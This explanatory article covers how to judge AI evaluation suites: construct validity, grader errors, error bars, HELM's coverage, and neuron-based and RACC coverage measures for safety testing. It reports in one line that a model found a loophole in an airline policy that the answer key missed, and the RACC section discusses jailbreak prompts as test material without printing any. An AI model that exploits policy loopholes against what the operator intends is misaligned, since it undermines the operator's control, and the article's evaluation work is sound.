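# How to judge when an AI evaluation suite is good enough: coverage, human agreement and the problem of ground truth

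## What an evaluation suite measures and what "good enough" means

An AI evaluation suite is a set of test tasks and grading rules that people use to find out what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A published suite that many groups use to compare models is usually called a benchmark. Developers run suites before they release a model, companies run them before they put a product in front of customers, and outside evaluators run them when a government or a buyer wants an independent view. They all rely on the suite as well as the system, and a suite can have flaws that don't show in the score.

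A company that wants to put an AI assistant on its customer-service chat might first test it on 200 tasks, or items, written by its staff. In one item, a customer wants a refund for a kettle that she bought ten days ago and that arrived broken. According to the answer key, the assistant should check who she is, refund $35 and confirm by email. A grader compares the assistant's actions with the key and returns a pass or a fail. The grader may be a short program, a person, or a judge model, which is a second language model instructed to mark the work. If the assistant passes 160 of the 200 items, its score is 80%.

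Real suites look much like this. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a support suite that covers refunds, cancellations and escalations. In τ-bench, a public suite, an AI agent deals with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), its grader compares the final state of the database with a target state.

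The 80% is useful only if three conditions hold. The items have to test what the job requires, which is a matter of coverage and construct validity. The grades have to match the ground truth, which is whether the assistant did the right thing. And there have to be enough items that chance doesn't dominate the result.

### Three ways to be wrong at 80%

A suite can do well on two of these and still fail on the third. Say the company has checked all 200 answers in the key and is happy with the margin of error, but the staff wrote every item from the refund manual. Half the real customers write about parcels that never came, many of them angrily, and the suite contains no messages like that. The 80% is then a good measure of how the assistant handles questions from the refund manual, but not of how it handles the company's customers as a whole.

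Suppose the staff now draw the 200 items at random from last month's real chats. This improves coverage. But the company cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 in the spring, and whoever wrote the answer key didn't know. On 30 items the assistant follows the current policy and the grader marks it wrong, so it scores 80% when it should have scored 95%. Adding a thousand items with keys based on the old policy would make the company more confident in the wrong score.

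Even if the items and the answer key are good, the suite may still be too small. Suppose a new version of the assistant scores 83%, three points above the current one, and someone proposes to switch. On a 200-item suite, that lead is a difference of six items, which luck alone can easily produce.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced an older, more general version of the worry about the refund manual when they wanted to measure things such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a score gives evidence for a claim about the thing it is meant to measure. Two of its parts matter most for the customer-service suite. Content validity is the degree to which the items represent all the important aspects of the job, and a suite with no lost-parcel cases lacks it. Ecological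 validity is the degree to which the test resembles the real setting. It is weak in a suite where every simulated customer is polite and gives the order number in the first line, even if the suite covers the right topics.

Bean and 28 other expert reviewers went through 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and the bar was low: a suggestion by the benchmark's makers that their design captured users' intentions better could count. In 12.3% of cases the makers took all their items from datasets that happened to be to hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. The harm from this can be hard to see. Candidates sit the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A suite built on old AIME questions would not predict how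 a model copes with larger numbers, where language models struggle. (The review leaves out suites that companies never published at a conference, so nobody should read its percentages as a verdict on in-house testing.)

Making a suite easier to grade can also reduce its coverage. A program can quickly check whether the database shows a $35 refund, but it can't easily check whether an angry customer went away satisfied. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can readily score. A company that keeps only the items it can grade easily will end up with a suite that tests refunds reliably but leaves out customer satisfaction.

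### The oracle problem

To mark an item, a grader needs some source for the right answer other than the assistant it is marking. Software engineers have dealt with this difficulty for decades and call it the oracle problem, a test oracle being any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys attempts to solve it. Inputs are the easier half of testing, because a program could write ten thousand customer queries overnight, but somebody would still have to decide what should happen in each.

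Barr and colleagues treat ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they accept that nobody has access to it except in trivial cases. Graders stand in for this oracle. A grader is sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. An unsound grader lets bad refunds through, while an incomplete one fails the assistant for a good solution that the answer key's author didn't think of. In general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete.

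Engineers can partly work around the lack of an answer key. Some faults, such as a crash, are obvious without one. Engineers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether an expected relation between answers holds. For example, if a customer rewords her complaint, the refund should stay the same, whatever the right amount is. Another option is to use an earlier version of the system as the reference. When these methods aren't enough, engineers have to rely on a person who knows the rules and the customers.

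τ-bench grades agents by comparing database records with a target state, a method that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* credits with "eliminating subjectivity". That is true of the comparison, but someone still had to write the target state. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the suite, reports that even after revision τ-bench contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single determinate right answer. Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the answer key allowed for, and the grader marked it as a fail. Anthropic sides with the model, though an airline might not.

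In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review the full records of 496 runs on four suites that test how AI agents use software tools, including the retail part of τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the official grade in 92 cases (18.5%), which included both wrongful passes and wrongful fails. The paper also introduces a rival benchmark, so the team had some reason to find fault, but other audits found problems at similar rates. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service suite with emotional users, reports that a manual review before release found 101 of its 580 tasks needed correction. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers five suites for agents that operate ordinary software and reports that 15.3% of 150 "fail" grades were wrong, either because the grader rejected acceptable work or because the task itself was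 broken. That audit reviewed only fails, so it gives no estimate of wrongful passes.

These rates are large compared with the differences that people use suites to detect. They also take fairly little time to discover. The review by Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 10.8 minutes of expert time per task, which would come to 36 hours for the company's 200 items.

Anthropic proposes another check that doesn't require an assistant. Two experts judge an item separately, and if their verdicts differ, the item needs rewriting. This catches vagueness, but not a mistake that both experts share. For example, two support agents who learned the old refund window will agree on the wrong answer. Some of the agreement between any two raters is also due to chance, which statisticians have ways to correct for.

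### How much 200 items can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from a simple supposition: the items in a suite are a random draw from a vast unseen pool of similar items. A different draw would have given a different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For pass-or-fail items it is

√(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of items passed and n is the number of items. For the customer-service suite this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), which is 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the company should read its score as 80% plus or minus about 5.5 points. If it drew fresh sets of 200 items over and over and worked out an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the assistant's true pass rate over the whole pool. Because n sits under a square root, extra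 precision is expensive. It would take 800 items to halve the margin.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the staff wrote 40 situations and phrased each in five ways. If the assistant always passes or fails all five phrasings together, the company effectively has only 40 independent observations, and the margin grows to about 12 points. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

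Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. In Miller's analysis, the uncertainty in a suite's score comes partly from this randomness and partly from which items happened to be in the suite. Running the same 200 items ten times gives 2,000 results, but it reduces only the uncertainty from the randomness of the answers.

Two imaginary assistants illustrate the difference. One passes the same 160 items every time and fails the same 40, so ten runs give the same result and the margin stays at 5.5 points. The other has an 80% chance of passing each item, so ten runs reduce the margin to about 1.8 points. Real systems lie somewhere between. In Miller's worked case, where the chance of success is spread evenly from zero to one across the items, even unlimited repeats remove at most two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

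The two assistants have the same score, but they would also be very different to own. Anthropic recommends that makers of customer-facing agents look at the chance that several attempts at the same task all succeed. Over three attempts, that chance is still 80% for the assistant with 40 fixed failures, and its owner knows exactly what to repair. For the other assistant, it is 0.8 cubed, or 51%. Repeats are therefore worth running to measure consistency, but they don't replace new items.

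*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar items. Repeated runs on the same items can give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. But a company that cares about how its system will perform for next month's customers needs generalized accuracy, so it also has to account for the uncertainty that comes from which items happened to be chosen.

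Few suites report any of this. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Where an interval does appear, it covers only sampling error, so the staff who wrote items from the refund manual and the staff with the outdated key could both report "80% ± 5.5" in good faith.

### Good enough for which decision

Whether a margin of error is small enough, or a grader accurate enough, depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network tells evaluators to settle that purpose before they choose a suite, and gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may mostly fear missing strong candidates, while another may mostly want to screen out weak ones. Every use of a suite involves a similar choice between avoiding false passes, which clear systems that should have been stopped, and avoiding false alarms, which stop systems that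 were fine. The two errors are seldom equally harmful.

An evaluation suite can be used to catch regressions, cases where an update breaks something that used to work. Anthropic advises that a suite for this purpose should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop stands out. If the assistant normally passes 196 of 200 items and passes only 180 after an update, the drop is clear without a statistical test. Anthropic thinks 20 to 50 items are enough early in a product's life, because changes at that stage tend to have large effects. If there is a false alarm, an engineer spends some time checking the failed items. The same suite would be nearly useless for choosing between two strong assistants, since both would pass almost every item.

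Ranking two systems usually means detecting a small gap. If the company treats its 80% and 83% as separate results, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the old version to 11 in favour of the new. It can narrow this interval by comparing the versions item by item, because items that are hard for both then drop out of the difference. Even so, Miller calculates that under plausible assumptions a tester needs about 970 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. With 198 items, the smallest gap that a tester can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 points with ten. Published rankings often ignore these limits. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. How much this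 uncertainty matters depends on the stakes. If both versions cost the same and switching is free, the company may as well take the one at 83%, since it loses little if that guess is wrong.

Ruling out a dangerous capability is far more demanding. A developer may have to show, for example, that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided. A false alarm would delay the release, but a false pass may give anyone with an account the means to carry out an attack. The average score matters less than it did for customer service, because one success in many attempts could be enough to do harm. Even no successes in 200 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%, by the statistical rule of three. Clumsy testing also makes a false pass more likely. The International Network warns that evaluators who do not work to draw out a model's best performance may underestimate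 what it can do.

A grader that rejects good answers makes a model look less capable than it is. In the customer-service suite that is a nuisance but errs on the side of caution, whereas in a dangerous-capability suite it can make the model look safer than it is. These errors can be large. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a harmless suite in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found vague tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the key had 96.124991. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%.

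## HELM: covering language models with a list of scenarios

Unlike the company in the customer-service example, which has one job to cover, the developer of a general-purpose language model can't list every use in advance. People use the same model to summarise news, answer medical questions and write advertising copy. In November 2022, a team at Stanford University published HELM, an evaluation suite for such models, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). They began by writing down what the suite ought to cover, then used it to test 30 models from 12 organisations. The models and their ranking are long out of date, but the method still matters because the team defined coverage explicitly, counted how much the suite covered and published a list of what they had left out.

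### Tasks, domains and languages

Most earlier suites were collections of datasets, and their makers usually scored models on accuracy alone. The Stanford team behind HELM first described the range of things they might test and then chose from it. Their basic unit is the scenario, which combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain has three parts: what kind of text it is, who wrote it (or whom it is about) and when it was written. One scenario might be answering questions in English about clinical notes written by doctors today, and another might be detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

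To choose tasks, the team started from the subject tracks of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing, and kept the tasks they judged to be user-facing. These were question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. They added a mixed category of text classification and represented the six tasks with 16 core scenarios. They also wrote or collected 26 more scenarios to test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

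HELM also aimed to score each of its 16 core scenarios on seven metrics: accuracy, efficiency, bias, toxicity, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, and fairness across changes such as dialect. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric, or 87.5%. The extra metrics sometimes exposed a weakness that accuracy alone would have hidden. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 72.6% on a set of questions about books and film scripts, but 38.9% when the team introduced typos and similar disturbances.

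HELM's long list of omissions includes clinical, financial and educational text, customer-service data, breakdowns of results by speakers' age or social class, and all languages other than English. The kettle company could have read all of HELM's results and learned nothing direct about its own assistant, though it would have found customer service listed among the gaps.

### Ninety-six per cent of what?

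Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of 16. HELM raised this to 96.0%, or more than 15. The earlier figure is generous because Liang and colleagues counted any published test of a model on a scenario, whoever ran it and under whatever conditions. Even so, some prominent models had no dataset in common in their original papers, so nobody could compare them directly. HELM tested all 30 models on the same items with the same style of prompt, which took $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

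Both percentages measure how much of the same table, 30 models by the 16 scenarios the team chose, contains a result. They don't measure what share of the uses of language models anyone has tested. If the team had chosen the 16 most popular datasets at the time, the "before" figure would have been higher without anyone running another test.

The count also depends on what the team treats as one scenario. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, counts once. So does RAFT, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes as a group of several datasets. Even when HELM reports a result for a scenario, that scenario may cover only a small part of its task. HELM tests sentiment analysis by having models judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The team had the engineering time to include only one sentiment dataset, and chose this one because it came with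 useful material for testing robustness. Customer complaints about faulty products also express sentiment, but they are written differently from film reviews.

### Why coverage resists a percentage

A tester who has run 400 of a computer program's 500 lines can report 80% coverage because the total is known. Messages to a language model have no useful total of this sort. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 words, nearly all of them nonsense, and any suite would cover a share indistinguishable from zero. Testers therefore sort messages into kinds and count the kinds.

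The sorting involves a judgement about what matters. Suppose the kettle company divides its customers' messages into ten categories: eight kinds of refund, lost parcels and general complaints. A suite that tests only the eight kinds of refund covers 80% of the categories. If a manager merges the refunds into one category, the same suite covers one category in three. If she counts conversations instead, it covers at most half, because half the customers write about parcels. All three figures are calculated correctly. Some researchers have looked for a less arbitrary total to measure coverage against, either inside the model or in the wording of its prompt, and others have started from records of actual use.

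Even a careful list of the kinds of language model tasks will become outdated. Liang and colleagues argue that nobody can think of the full range of tasks until the technology exists. HELM is itself an example, since it left interactive dialogue to a companion project and ChatGPT came out shortly after the paper.

Suppose an evaluator settles on a modest scheme of 10 tasks, 20 domains, 5 languages and 4 groups of users, which makes 4,000 cells. With 100 items per cell, the 95% margin of error for each cell's score is at worst 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Even this loose margin requires 400,000 items, while HELM's core ranking used about 65,000. If an expert checked the items at the rate Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers checked agent records, 10.8 minutes each, the work would take 72,000 hours, or 36 years full-time.

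The Stanford team avoided this explosion of combinations by covering tasks, domains and languages separately. In the imaginary scheme, 20 cells would then be enough, one for each domain, with the tasks, languages and user groups spread across them. The evaluator could truthfully report 100% coverage of each of these four dimensions after testing 0.5% of the combinations. This approach needs far fewer tests, but it can miss failures that appear only in particular combinations. Liang and colleagues give the example of toxicity detection on text by members of marginalised groups. A model could do well at detecting toxicity in general and at other tasks on those groups' writing, yet still wrongly flag their ordinary speech as abuse.

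### What HELM's successors changed

A year later the team cut the suite down in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which called the original "quite heavyweight". They dropped information retrieval because it was expensive to run, and calibration because many newer commercial models no longer provided the probabilities needed to measure it. To cover new domains, they added legal tasks, translation into English and questions from US medical licensing exams.

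They also stopped testing for robustness and fairness because simple measures of both had correlated well with accuracy. That is a fair reason if the aim is to rank many models with fewer tests. It is a weaker reason for someone about to deploy a particular model, because TNLG v2 lost almost half its score to typos despite the strong correlation across 30 models.

HELM Lite combined its results into a mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. This avoids adding up scores on different scales, but a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table, so adding a weak model raises the win rates of the rest. The rankings also partly reflected how well models followed formatting instructions. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which Liang and colleagues attributed to weaker instruction following. They warned that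 a model could lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

HELM Lite did not cover safety, open-ended instructions, dialogue or anything beyond text. To fill these gaps, the team added separate suites instead of enlarging one. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) uses a selected set of scenarios to measure different general abilities. By the time it appeared, there were specialised leaderboards for safety, instruction following and several languages. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) added another. Buyers can now choose the leaderboard closest to their own use, but it is harder to see what the suites as a whole leave uncovered.

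### How 445 other benchmarks defined their subject

HELM's makers at least said what they were trying to cover. To find out how common that is, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522, and human experts read them and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer filled in a standard questionnaire about what the benchmark claimed to measure, where its items came from, how its makers scored answers and what they concluded.

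A second reviewer independently read 46 of the papers. The two sets of answers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because agreement was only moderate and most papers had only one main reader, the review's percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest, but the large contrasts should hold.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a stated and widely accepted definition. Most papers (61.2%) also treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

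The makers often combined several ways of choosing items. Just over half (55.2%) defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked at least some items from it, much as the HELM team did, and 46.2% filtered a larger collection by fixed rules. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space, and 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. The lack of random sampling weakens the error bars as well as the coverage, since Miller's formula depends on random draws. Even the 16.0% of papers that reported uncertainty or statistical tests may have given a precise margin around a score for an unclear population.

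From these findings Bean and colleagues derived a checklist for makers of benchmarks. In brief, it tells them to:

1. Define what they are measuring, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep unrelated skills, such as producing a required format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and check their quality.
4. Report the weaknesses of any older dataset they reuse.
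5. Test whether models met the items in training, and keep some items private.
6. Justify the number of items and report the uncertainty in the scores.
7. Study the failures to see whether they reflect the ability in question.
8. Explain why the score matters for real uses.

They apply it to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. GSM8K does well on the first and third points, since its makers described the problems plainly and worked to make them varied. It does worse on the fifth, since models score much lower on newly written problems of the same type, probably because they had seen the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics word problems and object only to citing it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

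The checklist would have helped the kettle company, because its first point would have required staff to admit that their definition of customer service excluded lost parcels. The third point, that items should represent the whole range of a task, is harder to satisfy. Someone has to describe that range first, and the checklist includes no method for doing so, which leaves the problem of the denominator unsolved.

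### Estimating validity from patterns of scores

Psychologists often check a test by comparing its results with those of other tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematics, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the scores might only reflect how good a model is overall.

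Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, turns this idea into a statistical model. The starting point is the standard equation of factor analysis:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores on the various tests, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is the error peculiar to each test. A computer estimates L and f from the scores of many models at once. The difficulty with language models is that larger ones tend to be better at nearly everything, so the analysis may find one big "ability" that is really a stand-in for size. Kearns therefore makes each hidden ability depend partly on size:

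f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), w is the effect of size on each ability, and ε is whatever size doesn't explain. He also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the rate a model would achieve by guessing.

The data came from a public leaderboard of open models. After dropping those with missing results, Kearns had 4,395 models and their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on subjects such as sarcasm, dates and logical deduction. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. Scores on this factor rose with model size. The new model gave three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple parsing and counting, reasoning with some feel for meaning, and keeping track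 of changes over several steps.

He credits the size term with showing that the single general factor was an illusion, but his own comparison suggests that the S-shaped curve was mostly responsible. A version with the curve and no size term found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding the size term improved two standard indices of fit that penalise complexity, but measures of fit alone were slightly better without it.

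If a method has found real abilities, those abilities should also predict results on a test that wasn't used to find them. Kearns held out each subtask in turn, fitted the link between abilities and scores on the weaker 80% of results, and predicted the top 20%. His method's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the leading rival method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask, which involves working out when events could have happened.

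The number of models is also less impressive than it sounds, because many entries on such leaderboards are slight variations on one another. Kearns kept all 4,395, although he recounts that an earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. His tests were all multiple-choice puzzles, which he acknowledges are contrived and have no bearing on safety.

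Better data could fix much of this, but factor analysis would still be limited as a check on coverage because it works only on the tests that someone has included. It can show that several tests measure something in common, or that one test's results don't fit with the others. But if no test contains an angry customer, the scores can't show that the suite fails to cover handling anger.

### Whether a stated gap is better than an unstated one

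Defenders of HELM's approach can reply that every suite is incomplete, and that publishing an incomplete list is better than leaving readers guessing. A published list lets buyers check whether a suite is relevant to their own use, as Liang and colleagues advise practitioners to do before interpreting the results. It also gives other researchers something to work on. In 2022, Liang and colleagues listed medical text as a gap and said that the legal data could be more realistic, and within about a year HELM Lite had added tests in both fields.

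But publishing a list doesn't improve the score beside it. If one company carefully documented that its 200 items all came from the refund manual, and a rival drew 200 real conversations at random and documented nothing, the rival would probably have the better suite. The documentation makes the first suite's weakness easier to find, but only if somebody reads it. Many people who consult a leaderboard will see only the ranking, and the list of gaps in the original paper starts after more than 70 pages.

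A list of omissions also contains only what its writers thought of. Liang and colleagues admit that they overlooked one established task, turning data into text, when they decided which tasks were user-facing. Nobody could have listed uses that people had yet to invent. Once a suite becomes popular, developers have a reason to work on what it includes, so the untested areas may fall further behind. The team recognised this risk and cited the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

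The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of disclosure, because a suite that honestly describes its gaps is more useful than one with the same items that doesn't. Whether the items are sufficient for a given decision is a separate question, and the description of gaps helps answer it only while someone keeps it current. The Stanford team meant HELM to be a "living benchmark" that they would continually update. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. As people find new uses for language models, HELM will not cover those uses or record them as missing.

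## Neuron and prompt coverage: borrowing test criteria from software engineering

Software engineers usually measure coverage against the lines of the program they are testing. This five-line program decides how much the kettle company refunds:

```
def refund(price, days):
    amount = 0
    if days <= 14:
        amount = price
    return amount
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. One test, with a $35 kettle returned after 10 days, runs all five lines and scores 100%, but it tries only one of the two outcomes of the "if". Branch coverage is the share of such outcomes that the tests reach. It stays at 50% until someone adds a test in which a customer returns a kettle after 20 days and should get no refund.

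With both tests, both measures are at 100%, but the program could still be wrong. Suppose the company also promises a refund at any time for a kettle that arrived broken, and the programmer forgot that rule. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't reveal the omission. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests can't expose a fault in a line they never run.

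Neither measure is much use for a neural network. A network produces its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and nearly the same code carries these out for every input, so a single test item would take statement coverage close to 100%. The numbers passing through that code differ between, say, a polite question about a kettle and a furious message about a lost parcel, and they depend on weights that the network learned in training.

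### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines numbers from other units and puts out a number of its own, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose highest activation on the test set exceeds t) / (all neurons)

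In a network of four neurons with a threshold t of 0.5, a first input that produces activations of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 gives 50% coverage. A second input that produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 activates one new neuron and raises coverage to 75%. A tester would then look for an input that activates the fourth neuron, in the hope that this neuron contributes to untested behaviour.

The DeepXplore program searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several similar networks disagree. The disagreement replaced an answer key, so inputs didn't have to be labelled by hand, as *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) points out. DeepXplore's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones. But the program searched for disagreements directly, so its success in finding them doesn't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria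 for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised this objection to the whole line of work, arguing that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by deliberately searching for errors.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested the effect of raising neuron coverage. They took existing adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly until the network's answer changes, and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. With higher coverage, the attacks found fewer defects and produced less natural-looking inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models on tests from a coverage-guided search, and the models' quality did not rise along with coverage.

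### Neuron coverage on language models

Most of this research concerned networks that classify images. Ren, Song and colleagues tried seven coverage criteria on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026). The models were old and small by current standards. The largest of the three in the main comparisons was Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters.

One experiment asked whether coverage can tell a varied test set from a repetitive one. The varied set had 5,000 real texts. For the other two sets, Ren and colleagues took a small subset of these texts and made many slightly altered copies of each. (The paper gives the size of the subset once as 100 texts and once as a tenth of the original.) The smaller repetitive set had as many texts as the varied one, and the larger had several times more. A good criterion should score the varied set highest, then the larger repetitive set, then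 the smaller. Plain neuron coverage gave these results:

| Model | Threshold | Varied set | Larger repetitive set | Smaller repetitive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 0.966 | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| BERT | 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| T5 | 0.25 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Llama-2 | 0.75 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.284 |
| BERT | 0.75 | 0.830 | 0.746 | 0.657 |
| T5 | 0.75 | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.672 |

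At the lower threshold, only Llama-2 produced the expected order. The T5 result also shows that the larger repetitive set can't have contained all of the smaller one, because adding items can never lower neuron coverage.

Suppose a tester stopped adding items once neuron coverage reached 95%. On Llama-2, at a threshold of 0.25, the larger repetitive set would pass and the smaller one would fall short by 0.1 percentage points. On BERT, all three sets would pass with 100% coverage, and even 2,500 texts from a single category reached 99.9%. A rule to stop when coverage no longer rises would fail too, because coverage cannot rise above 100%. The higher threshold separates the sets better, but it leaves the varied set at 37% on Llama-2, and nobody knows what figure would be high enough.

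Some of the other criteria did better. Neuron boundary coverage counts the neurons that a test pushes outside the range of values they took on the training data. On Llama-2, the three sets scored 0.450, 0.362 and 0.263. This criterion, a close variant that uses only the upper end of the range, and a third based on causal links between neurons produced the expected order on every model. A family of criteria that measure how neurons in the same layer vary together produced it in only three of six cases. Over all criteria and settings, the order held in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation.

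A varied test set does not necessarily find errors. To look at errors separately, Ren and colleagues added two kinds of altered text to the original set. Both contained small changes, such as typos, but only one kind made the model answer wrongly. The two kinds raised coverage by nearly the same amount, with the texts that caused errors adding only about 0.3 percentage points more on average.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for new failures. Out of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 changed the model's answer. When the search kept and reworked texts that raised plain neuron coverage, the number was 1,604, a difference that chance could easily produce. Combining three criteria brought it to 2,045, a real gain for a few minutes of extra computing.

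### RACC: measuring coverage of safety-related directions

Most of what happens inside a language model has nothing to do with safety, so a tester checking whether a model refuses harmful requests may care little about the share of all its neurons that the tests activate. In *RACC* (February 2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring coverage over a much smaller set of internal features.

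They first give the model 100 harmful prompts and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its middle layers compute for each prompt. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which data vary, reduces these lists to 64 directions. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept. Among the five they examined, one responded most strongly to prompts about deception and another to prompts about weapons. The activation of direction j on a new prompt x is

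f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the 100 prompts and v_j is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test prompt activates above a threshold. It is the same calculation as neuron coverage, with directions in place of neurons. Another measure counts the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together.

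Wei and colleagues set three requirements for a coverage measure in safety testing. Coverage should not change when testers add harmless prompts or paraphrases of prompts already in the set, but it should change when they add successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. To test these requirements, they enlarged a base set of harmful prompts in four ways. The table shows the average percentage change in coverage on three models, using prompts from two public collections, SorryBench and ORBench. The neuron columns show the average for five older criteria.

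| Prompts added to the base set | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC clearly did best on harmless prompts. Scores on the neuron criteria rose sharply when Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts, which is reasonable for a measure of general variety but misleading for someone testing refusals. RACC did less well on paraphrases. On ORBench, paraphrases raised the RACC score by 6.7%, more than half the gain from new harmful prompts, so a tester could still inflate the score by rewording old prompts.

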